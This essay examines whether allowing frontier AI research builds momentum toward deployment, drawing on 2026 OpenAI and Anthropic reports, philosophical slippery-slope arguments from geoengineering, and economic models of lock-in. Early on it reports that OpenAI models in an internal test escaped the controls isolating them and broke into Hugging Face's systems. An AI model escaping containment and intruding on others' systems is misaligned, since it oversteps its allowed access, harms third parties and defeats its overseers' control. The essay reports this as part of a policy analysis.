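# Does permitting frontier AI research create momentum toward deployment?

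## What counts as research and what counts as deployment in frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models through capability research, which is work meant to make AI models able to do more. Deployment is the point at which a technology goes into real use. People who worry about frontier AI disagree over the stage at which the law should step in. Some hold that permitting the research makes deployment much more likely, because money, institutions and ways of talking build up around it until somebody uses the results, whether or not that is wise. Others answer that research does little harm by itself and that the law need only govern deployment.

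Both camps assume that research can be distinguished from deployment. This is harder with an AI model than with a bridge, because a bridge can't be used while it is only a design, whereas the same model can be the subject of an experiment and do useful work on the same day.

### From first experiment to published weights

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example because the company published several accounts of its development in the summer of 2026. A model of this kind begins as many small experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes how researchers design an improvement, write tests to measure its effect, build the software to try it at scale, and fold the ideas that work into a core training run. During this period only research staff can use the model, mostly to find out what it can do. Nearly everything is still reversible. The company can halt the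 run and delete the files, but it cannot recover the money it spent, and its researchers will still know which ideas worked.

Testing overlaps with training. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI discussed the suspicion on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and confirmed it on September 1. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it had the right tools and access.

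Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the lower "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. OpenAI thus accepts that some research is risky before any deployment. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a later internal cybersecurity test in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

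The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model for real work only inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines the term a little more widely, as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. That definition could include a model that staff can open but nobody relies on, whereas the narrower one counts testing as research. The users at this stage are employees, and sometimes other AI systems working for them. The company can still switch the model off, but code the model wrote may already be running in the company's software, and the model may have helped build later ones. A company may also choose to stop here and never release the model. Stix and colleagues argue that AI able to do the work of AI researchers can help the leading firm get further ahead, which gives it a reason to keep its best systems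 to itself.

If the company goes further, it may first give limited access to selected testers or private customers. It knows who these users are and can cut any of them off, though it cannot take back what they have already made with the model. On general release, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model through a product or a programming interface. The Astra models are now at this stage. The developer still holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. Withdrawing it is more disruptive than before because outside customers have built things that depend on it.

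Some developers publish the weights as well. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. The developer can take down the download page but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

### When the model does the research

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI sorts its safeguards by stage: sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale once outsiders have access. This division works less well for a model that helps build its successor.

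One example is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which is used by customers and by OpenAI's own staff, including many who are not programmers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports a twelvefold rise in non-developer users inside the company since August 2025. When a researcher asks an agent to watch a training run, the agent does a job that a person would otherwise do. OpenAI also studies how well the agent did the job, so the same session is also research data.

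On November 18, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete delegated tasks unaided, in a second report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated rates for August 1 to October 18 of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

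These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they do not mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. The choice of tasks also changed over the year. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better decisions about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. According to the summary of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on agents. That figure is what a researcher at the 90th percentile of use would have paid at OpenAI's list prices, so it is not the maximum or an amount actually billed. The median was $2,400.

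People still make the decisions that matter most to whether research creates momentum toward deployment. OpenAI said in its September report that its staff set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over the preceding six months, the agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgment, according to The Rundown AI, and credited people with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first main phase of training.

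Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports that AI has begun to automate more of the process of building AI. By Anthropic's own index, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision, so the figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

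Under the definition of internal deployment given above, all of this counts as deployment, because the model is doing real work, even though that work is research. A lawmaker who wants to regulate deployment but not research has to decide whether to accept that reading. Stix and colleagues found that the wording of many existing and proposed laws would permit it.

### Financial, institutional and discursive pressure

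Those who expect research to carry a technology into use have several mechanisms in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

Financial pressure comes from money already spent and from expensive equipment that earns nothing while idle. A small example comes from OpenAI in August 2026, when it confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after the first signs of the model's hacking abilities. Within a week, the processor allocation for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls will naturally flow into other research. This is evidence of pressure to keep expensive machines busy, but not yet of pressure to release anything.

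Institutional pressure comes from teams, jobs and routines that have come to depend on a technology. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent to a hypothetical question would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. A company that has reorganized its work around agents will find them harder to switch off than it would have a year earlier, even if the risks are the same.

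Discursive pressure comes from the way people talk. Forecasts, slogans and public targets can make one outcome look inevitable and any delay look like failure. OpenAI has announced that it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Once a company has named a date, its employees, investors and rivals can hold it to that date, and it has to explain any decision to wait. Public statements can also encourage delay. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the same holiday weekend that OpenAI described its faster research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

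### Why the order of events proves little

Every model now in use was once a research project, because developers must build a model before anyone can deploy it. The fact that deployment followed research is therefore not, alone, evidence that research creates momentum toward deployment.

It would be stronger evidence of momentum if heavily researched technologies reached deployment more often than lightly researched ones. Even this pattern could mislead, because demand may drive both research and deployment. Companies and governments pay for research on things people want, and people use the things they want. Demand would then be what statisticians call a common cause, which can produce a strong correlation between research and deployment even if research does not lead to deployment.

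In a hypothetical set of 100 technologies, 50 are in high demand and 50 in low demand. Of these, 40 of the high-demand technologies and 10 of the low-demand ones attract heavy research. However much research they attract, 80% of high-demand technologies and 20% of low-demand ones reach deployment. Among the 50 heavily researched technologies, 32 high-demand and 2 low-demand ones reach deployment, or 68%. Among the 50 lightly researched ones, 8 of each do, or 32%. Heavy research appears to more than double the chance of deployment, although it has no effect. The apparent effect disappears only in comparisons between technologies with the same level of demand.

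The same difficulty arises in the companies' own data. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose as researchers took up Codex, but noted that its supply of computing power had also grown, which would allow more experiments even without Codex. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR had much better access than most outsiders get. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. But METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Isolating one cause of faster research is hard even inside a single company, so claims about what research does to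 whole industries deserve at least as much caution.

Plans to deploy a model can also lead to research. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on what it called its "latest models intended for deployment". The company had decided what those models were for before it finished training them, which is normal for a commercial developer. So in some cases where research seems to push a model toward release, the developer funded the research because it already planned to release the model.

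Better evidence would come from cases where demand was similar but permission to do research differed, and from projects where people got bad news midway and had to decide whether to continue.

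## What exactly does the momentum argument claim?

Such cases are useful only if the claim they are meant to test is clear, and people who warn about momentum do not all mean the same thing. Philosophers have worked out the argument most fully for solar geoengineering, which covers proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the stratosphere. They usually call it a slippery slope argument, meaning an argument against a first step because it will lead to a later, bad one. Here the first step is a research program, and the later one is a deployment that should not go ahead.

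### How research might lead to deployment

The argument goes back at least to Jamieson's *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* (1996), which proposed four conditions for any deliberate attempt to change the climate. The attempt would have to be technically feasible, have reliably predictable consequences, produce socially and economically better results than the alternatives, and not seriously violate important ethical principles. Jamieson concluded that no project met these conditions, but feared that one might go ahead anyway because research often leads "unreflectively" to development.

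Jamieson gave two reasons. One is a cultural habit of thinking that whatever can be done should be done, so that anyone who opposes a new technology looks like an enemy of progress. The other is that a research program creates a community of researchers who have an interest in the technology. They are also the experts, and they often promise a great deal, so decision-makers find it hard to resist their advice. He took the second pattern from medical technology. In many cases, he wrote, people explore the social and ethical problems only after they have committed themselves.

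Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, added sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. He was answering Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who wanted research to proceed while scientists agreed among themselves not to test or deploy anything. Gardiner doubted that the work would stay within those limits, because people like to justify what they have spent and big projects usually create institutions whose mission is to promote them. The best time to stop a project may therefore be before it has sunk costs or such institutions. He also warned that a rogue government could use the published results however well the original researchers behaved, a risk that does not depend on momentum.

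The legal scholar Albert Lin applied the point to small geoengineering experiments. In *The Missing Pieces of Geoengineering Research Governance* (2016), he warned that sustained research could settle in advance whether to deploy, and he criticized oversight proposals for concentrating on the physical risks of individual projects. Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, cites Lin's view that even very basic and safe research creates "a scientific lobbying constituency for development and eventual deployment". If Lin is right, even an experiment that passes every safety review can add to the pressure for deployment.

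By the 2020s this literature contained many mechanisms under one name. Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, sorted them into five:

- research improves the technology's price and performance, and adds to sunk costs;
- it makes the technology seem normal and legitimate;
- it changes who holds power;
- it sets off hype;
- it advances development in small increments.

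Tang thinks the future is too uncertain to dismiss these feedback loops, though they may seem unlikely now. He does not claim that any of them will happen.

These arguments explain how momentum could arise but offer little evidence of how often it does. Gardiner cites only Jamieson's paper for the claim that big projects tend to get finished once they start, so the two are not independent evidence. Some influences also work against momentum. *The Slippery Slope(s) in Climate Engineering Research*, by Stelzer and Schäfer, lists societal opposition among the factors that affect a slippery slope, and a visible research program gives opponents something to organize against.

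A high completion rate would not prove that people were irrational, either. Suppose a project costs $10 million and yields a benefit worth $6 million. Nobody should start it. But once $7 million has been spent, finishing costs only $3 million more, so even someone who ignores sunk costs should finish. The bias that worries Gardiner appears only when people continue even though the benefit is smaller than the remaining cost or has become a harm.

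### Does research make deployment inevitable?

Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, took the argument apart premise by premise. In its stronger form, which he calls decisive, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Research into stratospheric particles will lead to their deployment.
2. There are decisive moral reasons not to deploy them.
3. Therefore, the research ought not to happen.

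A modest version of the argument replaces "decisive" with "serious" in the second premise. Callies accepts that there are serious reasons against deployment, such as harmful side effects and a lack of respect for nature. But a hard choice can have serious reasons on both sides, so the conclusion does not follow. The conclusion of the "decisive" version does follow if both premises are true, but Callies doubts both.

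He disputes the first premise by pointing out that much research never leads to a usable product. In the pharmaceutical industry, only about one compound in nine gets from research to development, and some of the others fail because regulators judge them unsafe. Even a finished technology may go unused. South Africa built a working nuclear bomb after a couple of decades of research, then abandoned the program and dismantled what it had made.

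Callies disputes the second premise, but agrees that deployment would be wrong now, when so little is known about its effects. The research is meant to inform a possible later decision. Ruling out deployment for good would require weighing all the reasons for and against it in future circumstances that nobody can yet describe. Most of those reasons concern effects on things like rainfall, and more research may be the only way to find out what those effects are.

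The two examples refute the claim that research always leads to deployment, but they are weaker evidence about how often it does. Regulators can refuse to approve a drug, whereas Callies himself noted that no regulator oversaw geoengineering research. Dropping a compound also doesn't necessarily end a drug program, because the company may keep looking for another drug for the same disease. Similarly, a frontier AI developer can abandon a training run and still release the next model. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up, so its case shows only that this is possible.

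Callies allowed that momentum could be real, but thought that institutions could keep it in check. He proposed several safeguards, including separate approval for each stage of research.

### A decision process that responds too little to harm

Andow replies that Callies has refuted a version of the argument that few people should want to defend. Jamieson did write that technologies often seem to move "inexorably" toward deployment, but Andow finds it hard to take such statements literally. He takes the worry to be that the whole process from research to deployment will not be sensitive enough to whether anyone has dealt with the moral objections. People hope that research will reveal the dangers in time for somebody to act on them. Momentum is the possibility that this won't happen, because nobody gathers the information or because those in charge give it too little weight.

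So there are at least three claims that can go by the name of momentum.

The inevitability claim is that deployment will follow if research is allowed. A single technology that was researched but abandoned before deployment is enough to refute it as a general rule.

The probability-raising claim is that research makes deployment more likely than it would otherwise be. This is almost always true, since research has to come before deployment, but that alone is not an objection to the research. For example, vaccine research makes vaccination more likely, and that is why people do it.

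The insensitivity claim is that research makes deployment more likely even when the evidence shows that deployment would do harm. This version can be true of a technology that usually gets abandoned, and the fact that everybody uses a technology doesn't prove it.

The momentum claim worth testing combines the last two: permitting research makes deployment more likely, and evidence of harm does too little to reduce that likelihood.

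Andow still has to explain why this would justify stopping or restricting research. He discusses an objection from the philosopher Hugh LaFollette, who observed that nobody calls it a slippery slope when a man drops a vase and it breaks. Someone who can show that an act will cause a disaster doesn't need the metaphor. People use slope arguments when several other agents must act before the harm occurs and its probability is well below 1, but they often draw conclusions as firm as if the harm were certain. The defender of a slope argument must therefore choose between a strong causal premise, which is implausible, and a weak one, which seems to support only a weak conclusion.

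Andow's solution is a precautionary principle, a rule for acting before uncertainty about a serious danger is resolved. His version of the argument has two premises. The first is that there is a credible threat that a serious and unregulated research program would create institutional momentum, making the process respond too little to strong moral reasons against deployment, with catastrophic results. The second is that the right response to a credible threat of catastrophe is to take precautions, which can include not doing the thing that poses the threat. He concludes that such a program should not begin unless governance can effectively counter the momentum.

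This answers both of Callies's objections. A threat can be credible even though most research never leads to deployment. Nor does anyone have to show that deployment would be wrong in every future, because the complaint is about a process that might lead to deployment even where deployment would be wrong. But the argument now depends almost entirely on whether the threat is credible, and Andow gives no test for that. He does not defend the precautionary principle in the paper, and he does not decide whether geoengineering research poses a credible threat, saying only that the answer will depend a lot on the kind of research.

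### Lock-in and two conditions for precaution

*Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* (2019), by the political theorist McKinnon, had already set out a more definite standard, using two conditions borrowed from the philosopher Henry Shue. The first, massive loss, is that the possible damage is very large. The second, threshold likelihood, is that people understand well how the damage would come about and that the conditions for it are accumulating. An exact probability is not required. McKinnon argues that when both conditions hold, precaution is required as long as its burden is not too great.

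McKinnon's example of massive loss is what climate scientists call termination shock. Reflecting particles would hide warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. If a war or natural disaster stopped the spraying after many decades, the hidden warming would arrive within years, leaving people and ecosystems little time to adapt. How bad this would be depends on how long deployment had lasted and how far emissions had fallen by then.

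The mechanism that could take a society from research to this point is lock-in, a state in which leaving a technology has become very costly even if a better option exists. McKinnon describes four feedbacks that could produce it:

- Economies of scale: a program is expensive to start, and once it is running, alternatives find it harder to get funding.
- Learning effects: the established program keeps improving through experience that its rivals lack.
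- Adaptive expectations: people get used to the program and come to prefer it because it exists.
- Coordination effects: each country has more reason to speed up its own research when others are doing the same, as in the nuclear arms race.

Geoengineering has an additional problem because, McKinnon argues, at some point the only way to test it further is to use it on the whole planet, and that test would also be the first deployment. Frontier AI has a milder form of this problem, since a model that helps to build its successor is already in use.

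Her four feedbacks do not all support the same conclusion, and she distinguishes two kinds of lock-in they might produce. A society can get stuck with one research program when a safer one was available, or stuck on a course toward deploying some version of the technology. Economies of scale and learning effects mainly explain why one program beats another, not why anyone deploys the winner. Coordination effects come closer to explaining deployment, because a country that fears falling behind has a reason to deploy that has little to do with whether the technology is safe. Evidence that an inferior product beat a better one therefore does not show that research leads to harmful deployment.

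The second half of threshold likelihood is whether the conditions for lock-in are accumulating. McKinnon calls this "an entirely empirical question" and considers it far from settled. She mentions some evidence that experts had framed the subject in ways that narrowed the options under discussion, but this falls well short of a commitment to deploy. She concludes that governments should be able to detect lock-in and shut research down if it appears, but she does not call for a moratorium.

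Part of McKinnon's argument does not depend on how things turn out. She imagines that research proceeds without such safeguards, that deployment follows, and that by 2300 all has gone well. She argues that the people alive then would still have a complaint, just as a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong. The complaint is about recklessness, but drunk driving is reckless only if it is dangerous, so McKinnon still needs evidence that ungoverned research tends to produce lock-in.

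Tang distinguishes the slippery slope, which is a process, from lock-in, which is a state that the process may or may not reach. Unlike McKinnon, he thinks it would be better to create lock-ins in the short term than to leave feedback loops unchecked, and he even calls lock-in something to encourage.

### Is refusing to do research also a risk?

The most obvious difficulty for Andow is that a rule against credible threats may forbid both doing research and refraining from it. Gardiner describes an argument called "Arm the Future" that reaches the opposite conclusion from similar premises. On this argument, cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but governments have mostly failed to do it. People may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, and geoengineering might be the lesser evil, but it will not be available without research now. If this threat is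 also credible, Andow's principle rules out refraining from research as well as doing it.

Gardiner and McKinnon both resist the parallel. Gardiner replies that there are other ways to prepare, such as cutting emissions and investing in alternative energy, and that research may not produce anything usable. McKinnon argues that research cannot serve as a precaution against climate change if it meets the two conditions for being a danger itself. More research also does not guarantee safer use, because a well-tested technology could be more dangerous than an untested one if a ruthless government controlled it, since it would be more likely to work.

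These replies weaken the case for research but do not defeat it. McKinnon agrees that climate change satisfies both of her conditions. She also treats the loss from forgoing research as modest, because at an early stage it consists almost entirely of missed opportunities. But if the technology would have averted a catastrophe, that loss is enormous. Doing the research and refusing it could each lead to serious harm, but only through a long chain of events, and calling either threat credible does not show which is greater. Research leads to termination shock only if the technology works, somebody deploys it on a large scale, and something interrupts the deployment. Refusing research leads to disaster only if emissions cuts fail, the technology would have worked, and people cannot develop it in time.

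Andow's conclusion is easier to defend than his principle, because it allows research under effective governance. McKinnon argues similarly. She imagines a researcher objecting that there may be no better precaution available, and answers that even then, research with provisions for shutdown is a better precaution than research without them. This works if such governance is possible. If it isn't, the choice between two credible threats remains, and the only way to make it is to compare how likely and how bad they are, which is the kind of weighing Andow hoped to avoid.

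The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, considered the slippery slope worry in its 2022 report. According to extracts published by C2G (2022), a climate governance initiative, the panel found "low agreement" on whether research and outdoor experiments will create a slope toward deployment or whether regulation can be effective. Andow knew of no earlier IPCC report that had tried to evaluate the worry, but he objected that the panel had assessed whether research will lead to deployment rather than whether there is a credible threat that it will.

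He is right that the finding does not dismiss the threat, because experts who disagree about whether something will happen have not ruled it out. But their disagreement does not establish that the threat is credible, and some of it may come from the confusion Tang described, with different people answering about different slopes. The two possibilities in the IPCC's sentence are also compatible, since research could create pressure toward deployment that good regulation can withstand.

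### An invented example

Some simple numbers show how much depends on which version of the claim is true. Suppose a technology has a 0.3 probability of being harmful and a 0.7 probability of being good. Without research nobody can deploy it, and the result is worth 0. With research, somebody deploys it with probability 0.8 if it is good, which yields 4. If it is harmful, somebody deploys it with probability *q*, which costs 10. The expected value of allowing research is then

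0.7 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.3 × *q* × 10 = 2.24 − 3*q*.

Research is worth doing unless *q* is above 2.24 ÷ 3, or about 0.75. If the harm is 30 instead of 10, the expression becomes 2.24 − 9*q*, and the threshold falls to about 0.25.

| Chance of deploying the harmful version (*q*) | Value of research if harm costs 10 | Value of research if harm costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.94 | 1.34 |
| 0.25 | 1.49 | −0.01 |
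| 0.50 | 0.74 | −2.26 |
| 0.75 | −0.01 | −4.51 |
| 0.80 | −0.16 | −4.96 |

In the top row, research raises the overall chance of deployment from 0 to 0.59 and is clearly worth doing, so a higher chance of deployment is not a problem in itself. In the bottom row, the process is completely insensitive, meaning it deploys the harmful version as often as the good one. If the harm is 10 units, research is only slightly worse than no research. If the harm is 30 units, research is a serious mistake, even though the process is no more biased than before. People who agree about momentum can therefore disagree about whether to do research because they disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be.

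The number *q* also combines failures to detect harm with failures to act on warnings. Suppose research detects a harmful technology 90% of the time, and decision-makers always stop when it does. If they deploy with the usual probability of 0.8 when the harm goes undetected, *q* is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. If they also ignore half of the warnings and deploy in those cases with the same probability, this adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.36, and *q* rises to 0.44. Better science would reduce the 0.08, but only a better decision process would reduce the 0.36. With half the warnings ignored, research would still be worth doing at a harm of 10 but not at a harm of 30.

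In this example, precaution and expected value can also recommend different choices. With a harm of 30 and *q* at 0.05, research has an expected value of 1.79 and a 1.5% chance of ending in harmful deployment. Someone who maximizes expected value would go ahead, but someone who follows Andow's principle might refuse if a 1.5% chance of catastrophe counts as a credible threat.

The example's largest omission is that another country or company might deploy the technology untested if the research is forbidden. Suppose this has a probability of 0.2, whether the technology is good or harmful, and doing the research would prevent it. At a harm of 30, forbidding research is then worth 0.2 × (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 30), or −1.24, instead of 0. The threshold for *q* rises from about 0.25 to about 0.39, which makes research easier to justify. But if research provokes rivals to hurry, as McKinnon's coordination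 effects suggest, the threshold falls. The example also treats research as free, ignores the possibility of withdrawing a harmful technology after deployment, and adds up gains and losses without considering who bears them.

### What would count for and against the claim

The momentum claim would gain support if projects with alarming test results reached deployment about as often as similar projects with reassuring ones. The claim would also gain support if decision-makers relaxed their safety standards as spending grew, without learning anything new about the risks, or if researchers inside a program recommended deployment much more often than outsiders who had the same data and no stake in the program.

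The claim would lose support if organizations regularly abandoned technologies because of evidence of harm, even late in development and after spending heavily. Such cases are stronger evidence when no regulator forced the decision and the organization gave up something valuable by stopping. The claim would also lose support if research often turned researchers into critics of their own technology, or if places that restricted research had just as much harmful deployment as places that allowed it.

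Many well-known cases provide little evidence about momentum either way. People would deploy a technology that works well whether or not their decisions were sensitive to warnings. A project that ended because the money ran out or the device failed doesn't show that warnings can stop one. Pauses are ambiguous too. OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in could mean that bad news changed the company's plans, or only its schedule. To tell which, we would need to know what OpenAI would have done if it couldn't fix the problem.

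The claim may also be impossible to disprove. Douglas Walton, a philosopher whose work on slippery slopes Andow discusses, noted that such arguments usually don't specify the point at which people lose control. Someone can then say that any unused technology has not yet reached that point. To be testable, a prediction of momentum has to name in advance a stage by which stopping should be rare, and the kind of evidence that should no longer be enough to stop the project.

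## When does a technology become hard to stop?

Economists who study competing technologies have looked for the point after which users no longer change course. The best-known model gives a way to calculate that point, and much of what people say about lock-in comes from this model.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two competing technologies, A and B, that each improve as more people adopt them. Users arrive one at a time in random order, half of them leaning toward A and half toward B. *Path dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, gives a version with simple numbers. Each user gets a value of 10 from the technology they lean toward and 8 from the other, and each value rises by 0.1 for every earlier adopter of that technology.

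If *a* people have adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, a user who leans toward B will nevertheless choose A when

8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, or *a* − *b* > 20.

Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone who arrives chooses A, and B never recovers. Until one side gets that far ahead, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. On average it takes 21², or 441, adopters for one side to get 21 ahead. Somebody who knew every user's preferences still couldn't predict the winner, because it depends on the order in which people arrive.

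This is an example of path dependence, in which earlier choices, including accidental ones, shape later ones. Puffert's real-world example is the width of railway track. The engineer George Stephenson used the width he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle, and connecting lines copied it. More than half of the world's railways still use it, although most engineers have favored a wider track.

Lock-in also makes a market hard to correct. Suppose A has 200 adopters and B has 100. A user who leans toward B now gets a benefit of 28 from A and 20 from B, so a subsidy of 5 for choosing B would not change their choice. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) warned that a large subsidy can instead drive out the leading technology altogether. He did not think every market locks in. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good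 dam sites run out, and if the gains from experience level off, two technologies can share a market indefinitely.

In this model, adoption produces the lock-in. Research, however costly, affects the outcome only if it changes what a technology is worth to potential adopters. Suppose a research program makes A better by 1 for every user, through better engineering, a technical standard or equipment that later users can share. Users who lean toward B now switch to A when it leads by more than 10 adopters, while users who lean toward A switch to B only when it leads by more than 30. The chance that A wins rises from 50% to 31 ÷ (11 + 31), or about 74%. Ten early adopters would have given A the same advantage. If research makes A better by more than 2, every user chooses A from the start.

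Lock-in on A is no great loss in this version, since half the users prefer A anyway. In a second version, which Puffert also reproduces, all users have the same preferences. A is worth 10 to the first user and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later user chooses A too. After 100 users, A has yielded 1,495 in total, whereas B would have yielded 1,885.

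The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that somebody could profit by preventing this. A company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first users and raise the price later. If nobody finds this worth doing, they argued, the cost of getting to B is probably greater than the benefit. Puffert replied that this strategy requires foresight, and people rarely know how good an untried technology will become. Arthur also assumed that nobody owns or promotes the competing technologies. That assumption fits track widths better than AI models, which companies own and can price below cost.

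Arthur also assumes that users are replacing worn-out equipment they can't do without, so they have to choose A or B. This assumption matters more for the momentum claim, because it means that his model, like McKinnon's economies of scale and learning effects, explains which technology wins but not why anyone deploys one at all.

The model comes closer to the momentum claim if users can refuse the technology. Suppose users who lean toward A learn that it will do each of them 12 units of harm. When A has 10 adopters, it is worth 11 units to the next user, who refuses it. When it has 50, it is worth 15, and the next user accepts the harm. News that would have stopped A early on therefore no longer stops it. Accepting the harm can be sensible, because A has become more useful. It is more worrying if the harm falls on other people, since users may then ignore it at every stage.

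### When research gives one design a head start

Nuclear power is the best-known case in which development work gave one design an advantage before a market existed. Cowan used its history to test Arthur's theory in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Cowan says the design has a reputation for being inferior to its rivals, and he attributes its dominance largely to the US Navy, which needed compact reactors for submarines and so adopted the design early and developed it heavily. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, light water was years ahead, and it had become entrenched by the time its competitors were ready.

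*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further and argues that light-water reactors blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. This is hard to verify, because nobody has built the alternatives in comparable numbers, and designs often look better before decades of use reveal their faults. The Navy's reactors also powered working submarines, so some of light water's head start came from deployment rather than research.

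Cowan's case shows that a program with one purpose can settle which design people later use for another purpose, but not that the program committed the United States to nuclear power. From the 1970s onward, American utilities canceled more than 100 of the reactors they had ordered.

A similar narrowing may have happened in AI. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) used a statistical topic model to sort a large archive of AI papers by subject. They found that the variety of subjects had stagnated in the years before 2022. Research involving private companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Klinger and colleagues attribute part of deep learning's success to accident, since the graphics chips that made it practical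 came from the video game industry.

These results describe the field before the current generation of models and concern the choice of research topics rather than decisions to deploy. Companies were already using deep learning in search engines and translation, so deployment may have narrowed the research rather than the other way around.

Geoengineering is a purer test because there has been a good deal of research and no large-scale use. Like McKinnon, Cairns (2014), in *Climate geoengineering*, noted how experts had framed the subject, which some authors saw as a sign of "cognitive lock-in". If they were right, research can produce a kind of lock-in by itself. But it would be much weaker than Arthur's, since people can drop a way of framing a problem without scrapping equipment or retraining anyone.

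### The dispute over the keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of an inferior technology that won. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the printer Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to this layout by rearranging his typewriter's keys until its metal typebars jammed less often. The gun manufacturer Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 of the machines in the United States, and rival inventors had already found other ways to prevent jams.

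Touch typing came next, and it used Remington's keyboard from the beginning. David identified three conditions that turned a small lead into lock-in, all of which depend on people using the technology. First, the typist's skill had to match the machine. Second, the more typists learned QWERTY, the cheaper it became for an office to use it. Third, typists could not easily unlearn it, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so the manufacturers switched to QWERTY.

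David also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse. Puffert agrees that Liebowitz and Margolis discredited the more dramatic claims for Dvorak. The ergonomic studies they preferred gave Dvorak an advantage of only 2% to 6%. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replies that even a few percent should be enough to win in a competitive market unless something prevents it.

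For experienced typists, the time and effort of retraining could easily outweigh such a small gain. Kay's point is stronger for beginners, who have nothing to unlearn but still need to type on other people's machines. Puffert also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's argument about typing lessons. So David may well be right about how QWERTY became the standard, even though he overstated the harm it did.

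Experiments have not settled how easily markets get stuck. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the economists Hossain and Morgan, who ran sixty laboratory contests between two trading platforms and never saw people get stuck on the worse one. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with groups of four Norwegian business students, who had to use one platform for the first five rounds and could choose for the next ten. With the original payoffs, most groups again moved to the better platform.

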